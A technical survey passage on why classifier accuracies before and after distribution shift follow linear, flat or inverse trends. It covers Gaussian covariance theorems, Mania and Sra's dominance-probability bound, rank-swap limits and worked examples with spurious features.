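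Photographs have this kind of uneven noise because neighbouring pixels tend to match, so brightness varies a lot between large patches and little between adjacent pixels. Miller and colleagues used this to test the covariance condition, evaluating one collection of CIFAR-10 models on test images with two kinds of Gaussian noise of similar strength. With equal, independent noise in every pixel, R² was 0.44. With noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.93. The models and underlying images were the same in both tests, so the covariance of the noise must account for most of the difference. However, matching pixel covariance does not fully explain when linear trends occur, because accuracies on images with artificial fog also follow a close linear trend, and fog almost certainly does more than rescale that covariance.

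### What later theorems say about trained models

Miller and colleagues' line applies to all linear classifiers, however their weights were obtained. Later theorems also fix the training procedure, which lets them cover shifts that change the shape of the covariance.

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, studied networks with one hidden layer. The hidden weights are random and fixed, and only the output weights are fitted, by least squares. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a linear function of the input plus noise. The function's coefficients are random, with every direction equally likely. The shift changes the covariance of the inputs but not the function. The number of training examples m, the number of hidden units n and the input dimension all grow without limit in fixed proportions.

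Suppose there are more hidden units than examples and no ridge penalty, so that the network interpolates. In that regime, the formulas for the squared error before and after the shift reduce to

E = A + B · m/(n − m) and E′ = A′ + B′ · m/(n − m),

where A, B, A′ and B′ do not depend on the number of hidden units. Eliminating m/(n − m) gives E′ = constant + (B′/B)·E, an exact line along which networks of different widths lie. Its slope is never negative. If the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, the slope is at least 1 for "hard" shifts, which move variance towards directions in which the training inputs varied little, and at most 1 for "easy" shifts, which do the opposite. For example, let a quarter of the directions have training variance 3 and the rest 1/3. A shift that gives every direction variance 1 preserves the average variance and is hard.

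With fewer hidden units than examples, A and B also change with width, and the relationship becomes strongly curved. A small ridge penalty adds only slight curvature. The theorem concerns squared error on untransformed axes, not accuracy on the probit scale, so results from classifiers support it only qualitatively. Among ImageNet models, Tripuraneni and colleagues found a slope above 1 on greyscale images and below 1 on the easy variant of ImageNetV2. The theorem does not cover shifts that change the target function, including the case α ≤ 0, or populations whose models differ in more than width.

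LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, allowed more variation among models and proved a result for classification. Their models are linear and trained with a convex loss and a ridge penalty. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and the correct label depends on which side of a fixed boundary the input lies. The number of examples and the dimension again grow in proportion. In the simplest version, the training inputs have equal variance in every direction within a subspace and none outside it, and the true weights are random.

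Within that subspace, the trained weights then equal a multiple of the true weights plus a random error that points in no particular direction. Let t be the strength of the error relative to the true part, measured in squares. The in-distribution error rate e satisfies tan²(πe) = t, and the shifted error rate e′ satisfies

1/cos²(πe′) = ν(1 + h·t).

Two numbers describe the shift. The first, h, is how much the shift amplifies the random error relative to the true part, and values above 1 make the task harder. The second, ν, is at least 1 and exceeds 1 when the correct label depends on directions in which the training inputs never varied. Changing the loss, the penalty's strength, the number of examples or the amount of label noise changes only t, and therefore moves a model along a single rising curve. Two such curves are:

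| In-distribution accuracy | Shifted, h = 4 and ν = 1 | Shifted, h = 1 and ν = 8/7 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 59% |
| 70% | 61% | 69% |
| 80% | 69% | 77% |
| 90% | 82% | 85% |
| 95% | 90% | 87% |
| 99% | 98% | 88% |

The second curve flattens near the top because even a classifier that is perfect in distribution misclassifies 11.5% of the shifted examples, as its weights contain no information about the new directions. The trend can therefore be nearly flat without any reversal or loss of the original features.

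When ν = 1, log tan(πe′) equals log tan(πe) plus a constant, so the relationship is exactly linear on that scale. LeJeune and colleagues note that this transformation closely resembles the probit. However, it matches the normal curve for *twice* the error rate (to within 0.01), so the relationship still bends on ordinary probit axes. For h = 4, the slope is about 0.56 between 60% and 70% in-distribution accuracy and 0.91 between 80% and 90%.

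This result is compatible with the covariance condition, even though one curve now holds when the shape of the noise changes, because the two results cover different sets of models. Miller and colleagues' condition has to hold for every possible θ, including weights that concentrate on the directions the shift damages. In LeJeune and colleagues' simplest setting, the trained weights err in random directions, so in high dimension the shift damages all of them by the same average amount. Their argument thus relies on the same kind of independence as the random Δ, except that the classifiers' errors are random and the shift is fixed.

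Without that structure, the single curve disappears. With an ℓ1 penalty in place of a ridge penalty, LeJeune and colleagues could prove a monotonic relationship only for h = 1. The relationship also depends on the performance measure. Under a shift for which error rates rise together, the logistic and hinge losses, two common training objectives for classifiers, may not rise together. For squared error in regression, the relationship is monotonic only if h = 1, and it is then a straight line. The theorem rules out an inverse trend in accuracy because the same boundary determines the correct label before and after the shift.

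Since h and ν depend on the features a model uses, models with different features should follow different curves. LeJeune and colleagues trained several network architectures to tell even from odd digits on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested them during training on a harder set, ARDIS. Each architecture followed its own curve, and the formula fitted all but ResNet50 well. The evidence is modest, because they chose h and ν separately for each architecture to give the best fit. Many of the networks also lost accuracy on ARDIS when their MNIST accuracy was around 90%, which is inconsistent with a fixed rising curve. LeJeune and colleagues attribute these dips to changes in the features during training.

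### From linear theory to deep networks

All of these theorems concern linear models, or networks with random hidden layers, on Gaussian data, but their results may extend to other models and to data such as photographs, which are not Gaussian. Miller and colleagues' derivation needs only the *score* to be normal within each class, and a score that sums many features can be close to normal even when the features are not. In their simulation, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which are not linear, also followed the predicted line. A deep network usually ends in a linear classifier on the features from its second-to-last layer, so the conditions on means and covariances can be checked on those features.

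Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, made that check for CIFAR-10 and its version with Gaussian noise. They compared the features' class means and covariances before and after the shift by cosine similarity, which is 1 when only the scale differs. For unmodified networks, the similarity averaged 0.69 for the means and 0.75 for the covariances, and the R² between in-distribution and shifted accuracy was below 0.4. They then used unlabelled noisy images to recompute the means and variances that the networks use to normalise their internal features. The similarities rose to 0.99 and 0.97, and R² to 0.99.

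The slope matched as well. Kim and colleagues calculated α/γ = 0.751 from the average change in the size of the means and covariances, and the line through the measured accuracies had a slope of 0.758. On ImageNet images with another kind of noise, adapted networks lay close to a line even though they still lost about 40 percentage points of accuracy. This suggests that adaptation doesn't produce the line simply by removing the drop in accuracy and so pushing every model towards the diagonal.

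This is good evidence that the Gaussian conditions matter in deep networks, but it goes beyond the theorem, which compares many classifiers on one set of features. Each network has its own features, so for different networks to share a line, α/γ must also be nearly the same in all of them. Its standard deviation here was 0.075. At 90% in-distribution accuracy, a network with the average ratio would score 83% under shift, and networks one standard deviation away would score about 81% and 86%. The method also has limits, since adapting only the final linear classifier gave an R² of 0.80, perhaps because the features themselves stayed misaligned.

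A more serious limitation is that the account explains trends better than it forecasts them. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't predict which real datasets will show a linear trend, and they don't explain why image corruptions tend to give cleaner trends on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Measuring α requires the class means of the shifted data, and so labels for the shifted examples, but anyone with enough of those labels can measure shifted accuracy directly.

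## The error-similarity account and how far it reaches

Mania and Sra's account, from December 2020, applies to any kind of classifier. It uses only which examples each model gets right and how often those examples occur before and after the shift. It doesn't assume a distribution of difficulty, as the difficulty account does, or a distribution of inputs, as the Gaussian account does. If the better models get right nearly all the examples that the weaker ones do, and the shift does not change certain probabilities too much, the models' accuracies before and after the shift must lie near a line.

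### Dominance probability

The idea came from research on test set reuse. Researchers had reused the ImageNet test set for years, and statistical theory allowed for heavy overfitting to it, yet the rebuilt test sets showed little sign of any. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, attributed this partly to the models' similarity. They defined the similarity of two models as the share of examples on which both are right or both are wrong. Across all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models, it averaged 0.85, compared with the 0.62 expected if the models' mistakes were independent.

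A similarity of 0.85 may be high or low depending on the two accuracies, which makes it awkward for models that range from 21% to 83%. Mania and Sra therefore used the dominance probability d, the share of all examples that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. If the better model leads by g, it alone is right on a share g + d, and

similarity = 1 − g − 2d.

If two models with 70% and 80% accuracy made independent mistakes, d would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and their similarity would be 0.62. If their similarity is 0.85 instead, d is only 0.025. When d = 0, the better model *dominates* the weaker one, and a set of models is *ordered* if this holds for every pair.

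The first premise is that d is small for every pair. On ImageNet, all values were below 0.09 and 76% were below 0.05, and they shrank as the difference in accuracy grew. For 30 CIFAR-10 models, all values were below 0.08 and most were at most 0.04. The values are small partly because d can't exceed the better model's error rate. Engineers who replace a deployed model also care about this quantity. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the "negative flip rate" as the share of examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, which equals d when the new model is more accurate.

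Real models are never quite ordered. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (Roth, Thede and colleagues, 2023) compared 466 random pairs drawn from 301 ImageNet models. Even when one model was up to 20 points less accurate than the other, on about 2% of all images it was right and the other was wrong, compared with about 0.03% for a network with random weights. These images were concentrated in a few classes with related meanings, especially for weaker models, so a shift that made those classes more common would raise d.

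Some of the measured dominance probability is due to chance. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) notes that predictions on single examples are noisy, so a smaller model can appear to beat a larger one on some examples by chance. This does not affect Mania and Sra's mathematics, which treats each trained model as fixed. But a positive d from one training run is weak evidence that the less accurate *method* learns something the better one misses.

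### What closeness requires

The second premise limits the shift. For any three models, an example has eight possible outcomes, from all three right to all three wrong. Those two extremes can be ignored, because a change in either moves the three accuracies up or down together. For each of the other six, let p be its probability before the shift and q its probability afterwards. The two distributions are (δ₁, δ₂, ν₁, ν₂)-close if

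(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂

for all six outcomes and every choice of three models. The proportional changes allowed are δ₁ downwards and δ₂ upwards. The fixed allowances ν₁ and ν₂ matter mainly for rare outcomes, which could otherwise never appear after the shift if they had probability 0 before it.

The 66 ImageNet models give 274,560 such outcomes. Mania and Sra estimated their probabilities on both test sets and found ImageNet and ImageNetV2 to be (0.31, 0.38, 0.005, 0.008)-close. An outcome with a probability of 10% on ImageNet therefore had a probability between 6.4% and 14.6% on ImageNetV2, and an outcome that never occurred on ImageNet had a probability of at most 0.8% on ImageNetV2. For 95% of the outcomes, the tighter values δ₁ = 0, δ₂ = 0.25 and ν₁ = ν₂ = 0.005 were enough.

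This is a far weaker condition than a small total variation distance, which limits the change in probability of *every* event. A shift could replace a third of the examples, all of which every model gets right, with examples that every model gets wrong, and still count as close. Every model would lose 33 points, so the linear fit would be as good as before.

### The bound and its proof

Take three ordered models whose accuracies differ by a, from the weakest to the middle one, and by b, from the middle one to the best. Draw a line through the weakest and the best, and let the residual r be the vertical distance from the middle model to that line. Mania and Sra proved that

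r ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂) · ab/(a + b) + max(ν₁, ν₂) + (1 + max(a, b)/(a + b)) · ν₂.

The proof is short. Because the models are ordered, only two of the six outcomes occur before the shift: the middle model and the best are right but the weakest is wrong, with probability a, or only the best is right, with probability b. Call their probabilities after the shift a′ and b′, and suppose for the moment that the other four outcomes still never occur. Shifted accuracy then rises by a′ from the weakest model to the middle one and by b′ from there to the best. At the middle model's position the line has risen by (a′ + b′) · a/(a + b), so

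r = |(a′ + b′) · a/(a + b) − a′| = |ab′ − ba′| / (a + b).

If the shift multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, r is 0. It is largest when one grows and the other shrinks as much as closeness allows. Substituting those limits gives the first two terms of the bound. The last term covers the other four outcomes, in which a weaker model is right where a better one is wrong. These had probability 0 before the shift, so each has probability at most ν₂ afterward.

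With accuracies of 60, 70 and 80% and the ImageNet values, the bound is 0.0345 + 0.008 + 0.012, or about 5.5 points. Moving the line halfway towards the middle model leaves all three models equally far from it, at a distance of r/2, or at most about 2.7 points here. For a whole ordered set, Mania and Sra showed that some line passes within

(25/64) · (highest − lowest accuracy) · (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 + 3 · max(ν₁, ν₂)

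of every model. Over the range from 21% to 83% this comes to 10.8 points with the full ImageNet values and 4.5 with the tighter ones. The largest residual of the actual fit on plain axes was 4.4 points. The near match is partly luck, since the models are not ordered and the tighter values leave out 5% of the outcomes.

There is no simple formula for models that are only approximately ordered, so Mania and Sra searched numerically over a grid of possible probabilities, with d up to 0.05 and accuracies again of 60, 70 and 80%. The largest residual was 8.4 points with the full ImageNet values and 4.5 with the tighter ones, so departing slightly from order loosens the bound without making it useless.

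The bound also suggests a different explanation for why the probit scale fits well. It is tightest near the two end models and loosest between them, so the models in between can curve away from a straight line. With the tighter values, the lowest shifted accuracies that the bound permits nearly match the fitted probit curve. Mania and Sra suggest that the good probit fit may be "a fortuitous consequence" of the models lying near that limit. The bound itself does not single out the probit scale, whereas in the difficulty and Gaussian accounts the scale follows from a normal distribution.

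### Why neither premise is enough alone

Without closeness, the accuracies of ordered models can easily depart from a line. Suppose three ordered models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. All three are right on 60% of the examples, only the middle and best models are right on another 10%, and only the best is right on a further 10%. If the shift changes these shares to 50%, 40% and 0%, the models are still ordered, but their accuracies become 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model lies 20 points above the line through the other two. Closeness with the ImageNet values would have kept the second share below 14.6% and the third above 6.4%.

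Closeness without similar errors fails too. In Mania and Sra's other counterexample, three models with the same accuracies of 60, 70 and 80% make their mistakes independently, and the shift stays within the ImageNet limits:

| Models that are right | Before the shift | After the shift | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the weakest | 3.6% | 5.7% | 2.0–5.8% |
| Only the middle one | 5.6% | 3.4% | 3.4–8.5% |
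| Only the best | 9.6% | 14.0% | 6.1–14.0% |
| Weakest and middle | 8.4% | 5.3% | 5.3–12.4% |
| Weakest and best | 14.4% | 20.0% | 9.4–20.7% |
| Middle and best | 22.4% | 15.0% | 15.0–31.7% |

The three outcomes in which the middle model is right shrink to about their minimum, and the three in which it is wrong grow. All three models are still right on 33.6% of the examples, and the shifted accuracies are 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The middle model's residual is 16.3 points, three times the 5.5-point maximum that the bound would guarantee for ordered models. The dominance probabilities are 0.12, 0.14 and 0.18, while none reached 0.09 on ImageNet.

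### When two models can swap rank

In that counterexample, a model that led by 10 points before the shift trails by 7.3 points after it. Mania and Sra bound the distance from a line but do not work out when the ranking can reverse like this. The following calculation uses only their definitions but is not in their paper.

Before the shift, the better of two models alone is right on a share g + d of the examples, and the weaker alone on a share d. A third model, whichever it is, splits each share into two outcomes, one where it is right and one where it is wrong. The closeness limits apply to each, so the fixed allowances count twice. After the shift, the better model alone is right on at least (1 − δ₁)(g + d) − 2ν₁ and the weaker alone on at most (1 + δ₂)d + 2ν₂. Therefore

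shifted lead ≥ (1 − δ₁)(g + d) − 2ν₁ − (1 + δ₂)d − 2ν₂.

With the full ImageNet values, the right-hand side is 0.69(g − d) − 0.026, which is positive whenever g exceeds d by more than about 3.8 points.

| Dominance probability d | A swap needs a lead below (full ImageNet values) | A swap needs a lead below (tighter values) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 0.05 | 8.8 points | 3.3 points |
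| 0.09 | 12.8 points | 4.3 points |

The swap between PNASNet and NASNet, which were 0.4 points apart on ImageNet, is well inside these limits. The same limits apply to a flat trend, because it requires the lead under distribution shift to be zero.

An inverse trend over a wide range of accuracy is much harder to get. Under a shift as close as ImageNetV2, models with 60% and 90% accuracy could swap ranks only if d were above 0.26, which is impossible because d cannot exceed the better model's error rate of 0.10. Models with 50% and 70% accuracy could swap only if d were above 0.16, more than the 0.15 that independent mistakes would give. A wide inverse trend therefore needs a larger shift, or models whose mistakes overlap less than independent mistakes would.

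A large shift alone isn't enough to reverse the ranking when the models are ordered, because multiplying a probability of 0 by any factor leaves it at 0. Suppose the lead is 20 points and δ₁ stays at 0.31. A reversal then needs ν₁ + ν₂ to be at least 0.069, over five times the ImageNet total. If the better model's advantage does not shrink further, the shifted data must contain many examples that the weaker model gets right and the better one gets wrong, of a kind almost absent from the original data. CIFAR-10-NEG contains 1,000 images selected for roughly this property, and networks lose accuracy on it as they improve.

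The cat-and-dog rules from the start show that closeness can fail when models use different features. The background rule is right 90% of the time and the muzzle rule 85%. If their errors are independent within each species, only the muzzle rule is right on 8.5% of the original photographs, a dominance probability within the ImageNet range. When half the photographs of each species are taken indoors, this share rises to 42.5%, whereas closeness with the ImageNet values would cap it at about 13.3%. The muzzle rule then leads by 35 percentage points, but under that cap it could lead by at most 5.

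### An explanation after the fact

Anyone can measure dominance probabilities in advance on the original test set, but measuring closeness, like measuring α in the Gaussian account, requires labelled shifted data. Those data would already show whether the accuracies form a line. Any two distributions also satisfy the premise for some values of δ and ν, so it rules nothing out until someone limits how large those values may be. The account can therefore explain a breakdown more easily than it can forecast one. Miller and colleagues noted in 2021 that Mania and Sra had checked their condition only on rebuilt test sets, and left open whether the condition could be used to predict which shifts produce linear trends.

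Mania and Sra reply that closeness concerns only a limited number of measurable outcomes and allows exceptions even among those. Suppose four models are numbered 1 to 4, from weakest to best. If the limits hold for models 1, 2 and 4 and for models 1, 3 and 4, then models 2 and 3 both lie near the line through 1 and 4. The limits need not also hold for models 1, 2 and 3.

Mania and Sra needed this argument for the 67th ImageNet model, the Fisher-vector model that they left out. Including it adds 12,870 outcomes, of which 666 violate the ImageNet limits and 195 form clusters far from the rest. All 67 models still lie close to a line. Mania and Sra do not know why this model's outcomes shifted so much. The case supports their claim that the argument holds despite some violations, but it also means that a violation of closeness is not in itself a reason to expect models to depart from the line.

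CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt version, CIFAR-10.1, are a harder test, with δ₁ = 0, δ₂ = 1.7, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.02. With these values, the rank-swap formula permits a swap whenever the lead is below 1.7d + 0.05, which is 11.8 points at d = 0.04. The weakest and best models in the published summary are 12.8 points apart, so the guarantee rules out almost no swaps among the models. Yet the linear trend on this pair of test sets is among the closest on record.

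Mania and Sra concede that δ₂ = 1.7 gives a poor guarantee. They point out that only outcomes with a probability of at most 3% on CIFAR-10 need a value that large, and that δ₂ = 0.8 and ν₂ = 0.01 would cover over 95% of all outcomes. Curved limits could also replace the straight-line ones, since the absolute changes in probability are small. These are reasonable repairs to the proof, but choosing them also requires the results under shift.

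Unlabelled data from the shifted distribution can be used to check whether accuracies before and after the shift are likely to follow a line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often two networks make the same prediction, which requires no labels. On the six of eight main shifts where accuracies closely followed a line, agreement before and after the shift did too, with nearly the same slope (0.97 against 0.95 on ImageNetV2). On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, both relationships were weak, with an R² of 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement.

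The match in slope appeared only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues report it as an observed regularity, not as a consequence of Mania and Sra's premises. In a task with two classes, exactly one model is right whenever two models disagree, so the disagreement rate is the sum of the shares of examples on which each alone is right. The model with the larger share is more accurate. Two models that disagree on 20% of the shifted examples may therefore differ in accuracy by up to 20 points, in either direction.

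### Leaving the line, and why models are alike

According to Mania and Sra, a new model can be more robust than its predecessors in three ways. First, if the line's slope is greater than 1, as it is on ImageNetV2, a more accurate model can lose fewer points while staying on the line, which gives it no effective robustness. Second, the shift may turn out to be larger than it seemed, because some of the outcomes in which the new model is right may become far more common after the shift than the old closeness values allow, perhaps because the model learned from different data. Third, the new model can make different mistakes from the older ones, in which case it may land above or below the line even though the distributions remain close.

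Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP makes different mistakes. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tested both premises on CLIP and another pretrained model that lay above the ImageNet line. Both models had higher dominance probabilities than any of the ordinary models, while 99.8% of the three-model outcomes stayed within the ImageNet closeness limits. Most of those outcomes involve only ordinary models, but Andreassen and colleagues saw no clear violation for the two models above the line either. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet still had unusually high dominance probabilities but almost no effective robustness, so a model with dissimilar errors does not always depart from the line.

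Mania and Sra left open why ordinary models make such similar mistakes, and wondered whether the training data, the types of model or something else was responsible. Training data seem to matter a great deal. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared pairs of models whose training differed by increasing amounts, from a new random initialisation up to a different dataset. The share of examples that only one of the two models got right grew as their training differed more, and was largest when they were trained on different datasets. A population of models trained entirely on ImageNet is therefore a favourable case for the similarity premise.

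Later work on language models suggests that errors can also converge across developers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. More capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency, and found that models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors. Both papers measure whether two models choose the same wrong answer, which does not affect the dominance probability, so they support the premise only indirectly. If the premise does hold better for more capable models, they should swap ranks less often under a given shift, but they could all still lose accuracy together.

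## Features whose relation to the label weakens or reverses

Rules that use only the background or only the muzzle are extreme cases. Most trained classifiers combine core and spurious features, and their accuracy after a shift depends on how much weight they give to each. In a simple Gaussian setting, a short calculation shows when increasing in-distribution accuracy reduces accuracy after the shift.

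### One core feature and one spurious feature

The worked example below is an original calculation rather than a published result, but its assumptions are standard. For example, *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) also starts from Gaussian features, only some of which keep their relation to the label.

Two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common. The core feature is normal with mean y and variance 1, before and after the shift. The spurious feature also has variance 1, but its mean is ρy before the shift and ρ′y afterwards. Given the label, the two features are independent. A classifier adds b times the spurious feature to the core feature and predicts the sign of the sum. Multiplied by the label, that sum has mean 1 + bρ and standard deviation √(1 + b²) before the shift, so the probit accuracies are

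a = (1 + bρ) / √(1 + b²) in distribution and a′ = (1 + bρ′) / √(1 + b²) under shift.

With ρ = 1, the two features are equally informative in the training distribution. The table gives accuracies for five weights and three shifts, which respectively halve, remove and reverse the spurious relation.

| Weight b | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted, ρ′ = 0.5 | Shifted, ρ′ = 0 | Shifted, ρ′ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
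| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.7% | 86.2% | 83.4% | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 0.75 | 91.9% | 86.4% | 78.8% | 57.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

The derivative of a with respect to b is (ρ − b) / (1 + b²)^(3/2), which is positive below b = ρ and negative above it. In-distribution accuracy therefore peaks at b = ρ and, by the same calculation, shifted accuracy peaks at b = ρ′. Between the two peaks, one accuracy rises while the other falls. Dividing the two derivatives gives the slope of the trend on the probit scale:

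slope = (ρ′ − b) / (ρ − b).

As b grows from 0 towards ρ, the slope starts at ρ′/ρ, reaches zero at b = ρ′ and then becomes steeply negative. This can happen even if the spurious relation doesn't reverse. In the column for ρ′ = 0.5, the feature is still positively related to the label after the shift, yet raising b from 0.5 to 1 increases accuracy by 1.1 points in distribution and reduces it by 1.3 points under shift. If ρ′ is zero or negative, the two accuracies move in opposite directions over the whole range from b = 0 to b = ρ. If the relation gets stronger, they move in opposite directions for b between ρ and ρ′.

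The stretch may be too small to detect. At ρ′ = 0.8, it covers only the weights between 0.8 and 1, where both accuracies change by less than 0.2 points. Sampling error on a test set of 10,000 images would hide changes this small.

These trends can occur while all the classifiers stay well above chance under shift, as they do when ρ′ = 0, because the classifiers share a core feature that still predicts the label. The inverse trend that the Gaussian account gives when α is negative requires shifted accuracies below 50%.

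When a population of classifiers includes weights both above and below ρ, accuracy under shift can vary widely at a single in-distribution accuracy. For example, classifiers with b = 0.5 and b = 2 both have an in-distribution accuracy of 91.0%, because the two features are interchangeable before the shift. Under the reversed relation, the classifier with b = 0.5 scores 67.3% and the one with b = 2 scores 32.7%.

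### When the classifiers differ only in noise

Classifiers can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the spurious feature. Add a nuisance feature that is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the label, and give it weight c. It leaves the mean of the score alone and raises the standard deviation to √(1 + b² + c²), so

a = (1 + bρ) / √(1 + b² + c²) and a′ = (1 + bρ′) / √(1 + b² + c²).

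If b is the same for every classifier and only c varies, the square root cancels from the ratio, and

a′ = a · (1 + bρ′) / (1 + bρ).

This is an exact line through the point where both accuracies are 50%. When b and ρ are positive, its slope is positive if ρ′ > −1/b, zero if ρ′ = −1/b and negative if ρ′ < −1/b. The next table keeps ρ = 1 and ρ′ = −1 (a full reversal) and varies c within three populations. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy followed by shifted accuracy.

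| Population | c = 0 | c = 2 | c = 4 | Slope on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 91.0%, 67.3% | 74.4%, 58.6% | 64.1%, 54.8% | 1/3 |
| b = 1 | 92.1%, 50.0% | 79.3%, 50.0% | 68.1%, 50.0% | 0 |
| b = 2 | 91.0%, 32.7% | 84.1%, 36.9% | 74.4%, 41.4% | −1/3 |

Across three populations, the same shift produces a rising, a flat and an inverse trend between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift, each exactly linear. In the population with the rising trend, removing noise improves accuracy under shift because the core feature outweighs the misleading one. In the population with the inverse trend, the misleading feature dominates, and noise improves accuracy under shift by reducing that feature's influence.

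Training on fewer examples can raise c, because a small sample gives less evidence that a feature is irrelevant. Wrong labels can also raise c. Models that differ only in the amount of training data may therefore resemble one row of this table, if b stays roughly constant. Models that differ in the strength of a penalty on spurious features would instead move mainly along the curve in the first table.

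### Spurious features that only become noisier

Teney and colleagues proved a related result for a shift that leaves the average of each spurious feature alone and changes only its noise. They worked with regression, where the target y is a number and the model minimises squared error. The data follow two equations:

y = γ·x_core + ε and x_spurious = y + α·η,

where ε and η are independent, symmetric noise terms with mean zero and light tails. The coefficients γ are the same before and after the shift. Each spurious feature has its own noise scale α, and the shift may change it.

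The model is a linear regression on a subset of the features, with the best coefficients for the training distribution. According to the theorem, adding one more spurious feature to the subset lowers in-distribution error and raises error under the shifted distribution if two conditions hold. The first is an assumption about non-zero projections, which ensures that the features matter to the fit, since otherwise one could drop them. The second is that the new feature's α² changes enough.

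The proof shows how large the change in α² must be by splitting shifted error into two parts. The first is the error that would remain after refitting the model to the shifted data. The second is the excess error from using coefficients suited to the training distribution. A new feature reduces the first part, because extra information can only improve a refitted model. But because the feature's noise changes under the shift, it also adds a term to the second part that contains the square of the change in α². The theorem requires this term to outweigh the combined effect of everything else, including the features already in the model.

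Suppose there is one spurious feature, with noise variance α² = 1 in the training distribution, and the core features alone leave a squared error of 1. The best regression then averages the core prediction and the spurious feature, which reduces the error to 0.5. If the noise variance after the shift is v, the error becomes (1 + v)/4, which is worse than the core-only error once v exceeds 3. More generally, if the core-only error is s², the core-only model does better only when the noise variance after the shift exceeds s² + 2α², which is more than twice its training value.

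Teney and colleagues state that their result also holds for classification, and the two-feature example is consistent with this. With ρ = 1 and b = 1, raising the variance of the spurious feature to v gives a shifted probit accuracy of 2/√(1 + v). This falls below 1, the value for the core feature alone, when v exceeds the same threshold of 3.

The published condition refers to the size of the change in α² and not its direction. In these small examples, however, only an increase in noise does harm, and a spurious feature that becomes *less* noisy lowers the shifted error. A further spurious feature need not do harm either. Suppose each one has α² = 1 in training and a noise variance of 9 after the shift:

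| Spurious features in the model | In-distribution error | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

The first spurious feature raises the shifted error, while the second and third lower it because their independent noise partly averages out. Models with one, two and three spurious features would therefore form a rising trend in performance, although all three do worse after the shift than the model with none. The theorem shows that an inverse relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy is possible in a linear model even when no feature's relation to the label reverses, but it doesn't imply that each additional spurious feature raises the shifted error.

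Teney and colleagues also propose what they call an informal ordering of trends by the size of the shift. In this ordering, mild shifts give a rising trend, larger shifts make more features spurious and are likely to break the trend, and extreme shifts leave hardly any learnable feature useful. Size alone doesn't determine the trend, however, since the fully reversed relation above gave three different trends for three populations.

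### Why training uses spurious features

When the core feature leaves errors, a trained classifier can end up with a large b because the spurious feature corrects some of those errors in distribution. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation where shape alone predicts the label about 85% of the time. Colour agrees with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p after the shift. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, the training accuracy of an ordinary classifier rose towards 99% and its shifted accuracy fell to 14%, while a shape-only classifier stayed near 85% on both. At p = 0.98, a colour-only rule would score 2% after the shift, so the ordinary classifier must still have made some use of shape. Each value of p gives a different training distribution, so these results don't form a trend across models on one pair of distributions.

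Classifiers also use spurious features when the core features are sufficient, which is harder to explain. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for the cause in tasks that they made as easy as possible. They imposed five constraints:

- The core features determine the label perfectly.
- Their distribution is the same before and after the shift.
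- Given the label, the spurious feature is independent of the core features.
- The spurious feature takes only two values in training, +B and −B.
- The classifier receives the core and spurious features as separate inputs, so it doesn't have to disentangle them.

These constraints exclude the usual explanations, such as core features that are only partly informative, so it is unclear why a classifier would use the spurious feature. Suppose the core feature equals y, and the spurious feature equals yB with probability p and −yB otherwise. The data then consist of four points at the corners of a rectangle. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its label. It puts no weight on the spurious feature, however high p is, as long as the training data include both examples where that feature equals yB and examples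 where it equals −yB.

Real data lack this symmetry. On random features computed from MNIST digits, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a max-margin classifier needs larger weights to separate more training examples. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more unusual examples. The examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label are the majority, so separating all the examples by core features alone takes larger weights than separating only the minority that way. They call this difference a geometric skew. Because of it, the classifier can keep its weights smaller overall by using the spurious feature to separate much of the majority and small core weights to separate the rest.

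Suppose, for example, that the closest majority examples have a core value of 1 in the direction of their label, the closest minority examples have a core value of 3, and B = 1. With core weight w and spurious weight s, the max-margin classifier minimizes w² + s² subject to w + s ≥ 1 and 3w − s ≥ 1. The solution is w = s = 0.5, which gives both features equal weight and has a sum of squares of 0.5. A classifier that used only the core feature would need w = 1, for a sum of 1. If the spurious feature then flips, the closest majority examples receive a score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which puts them on the decision boundary.

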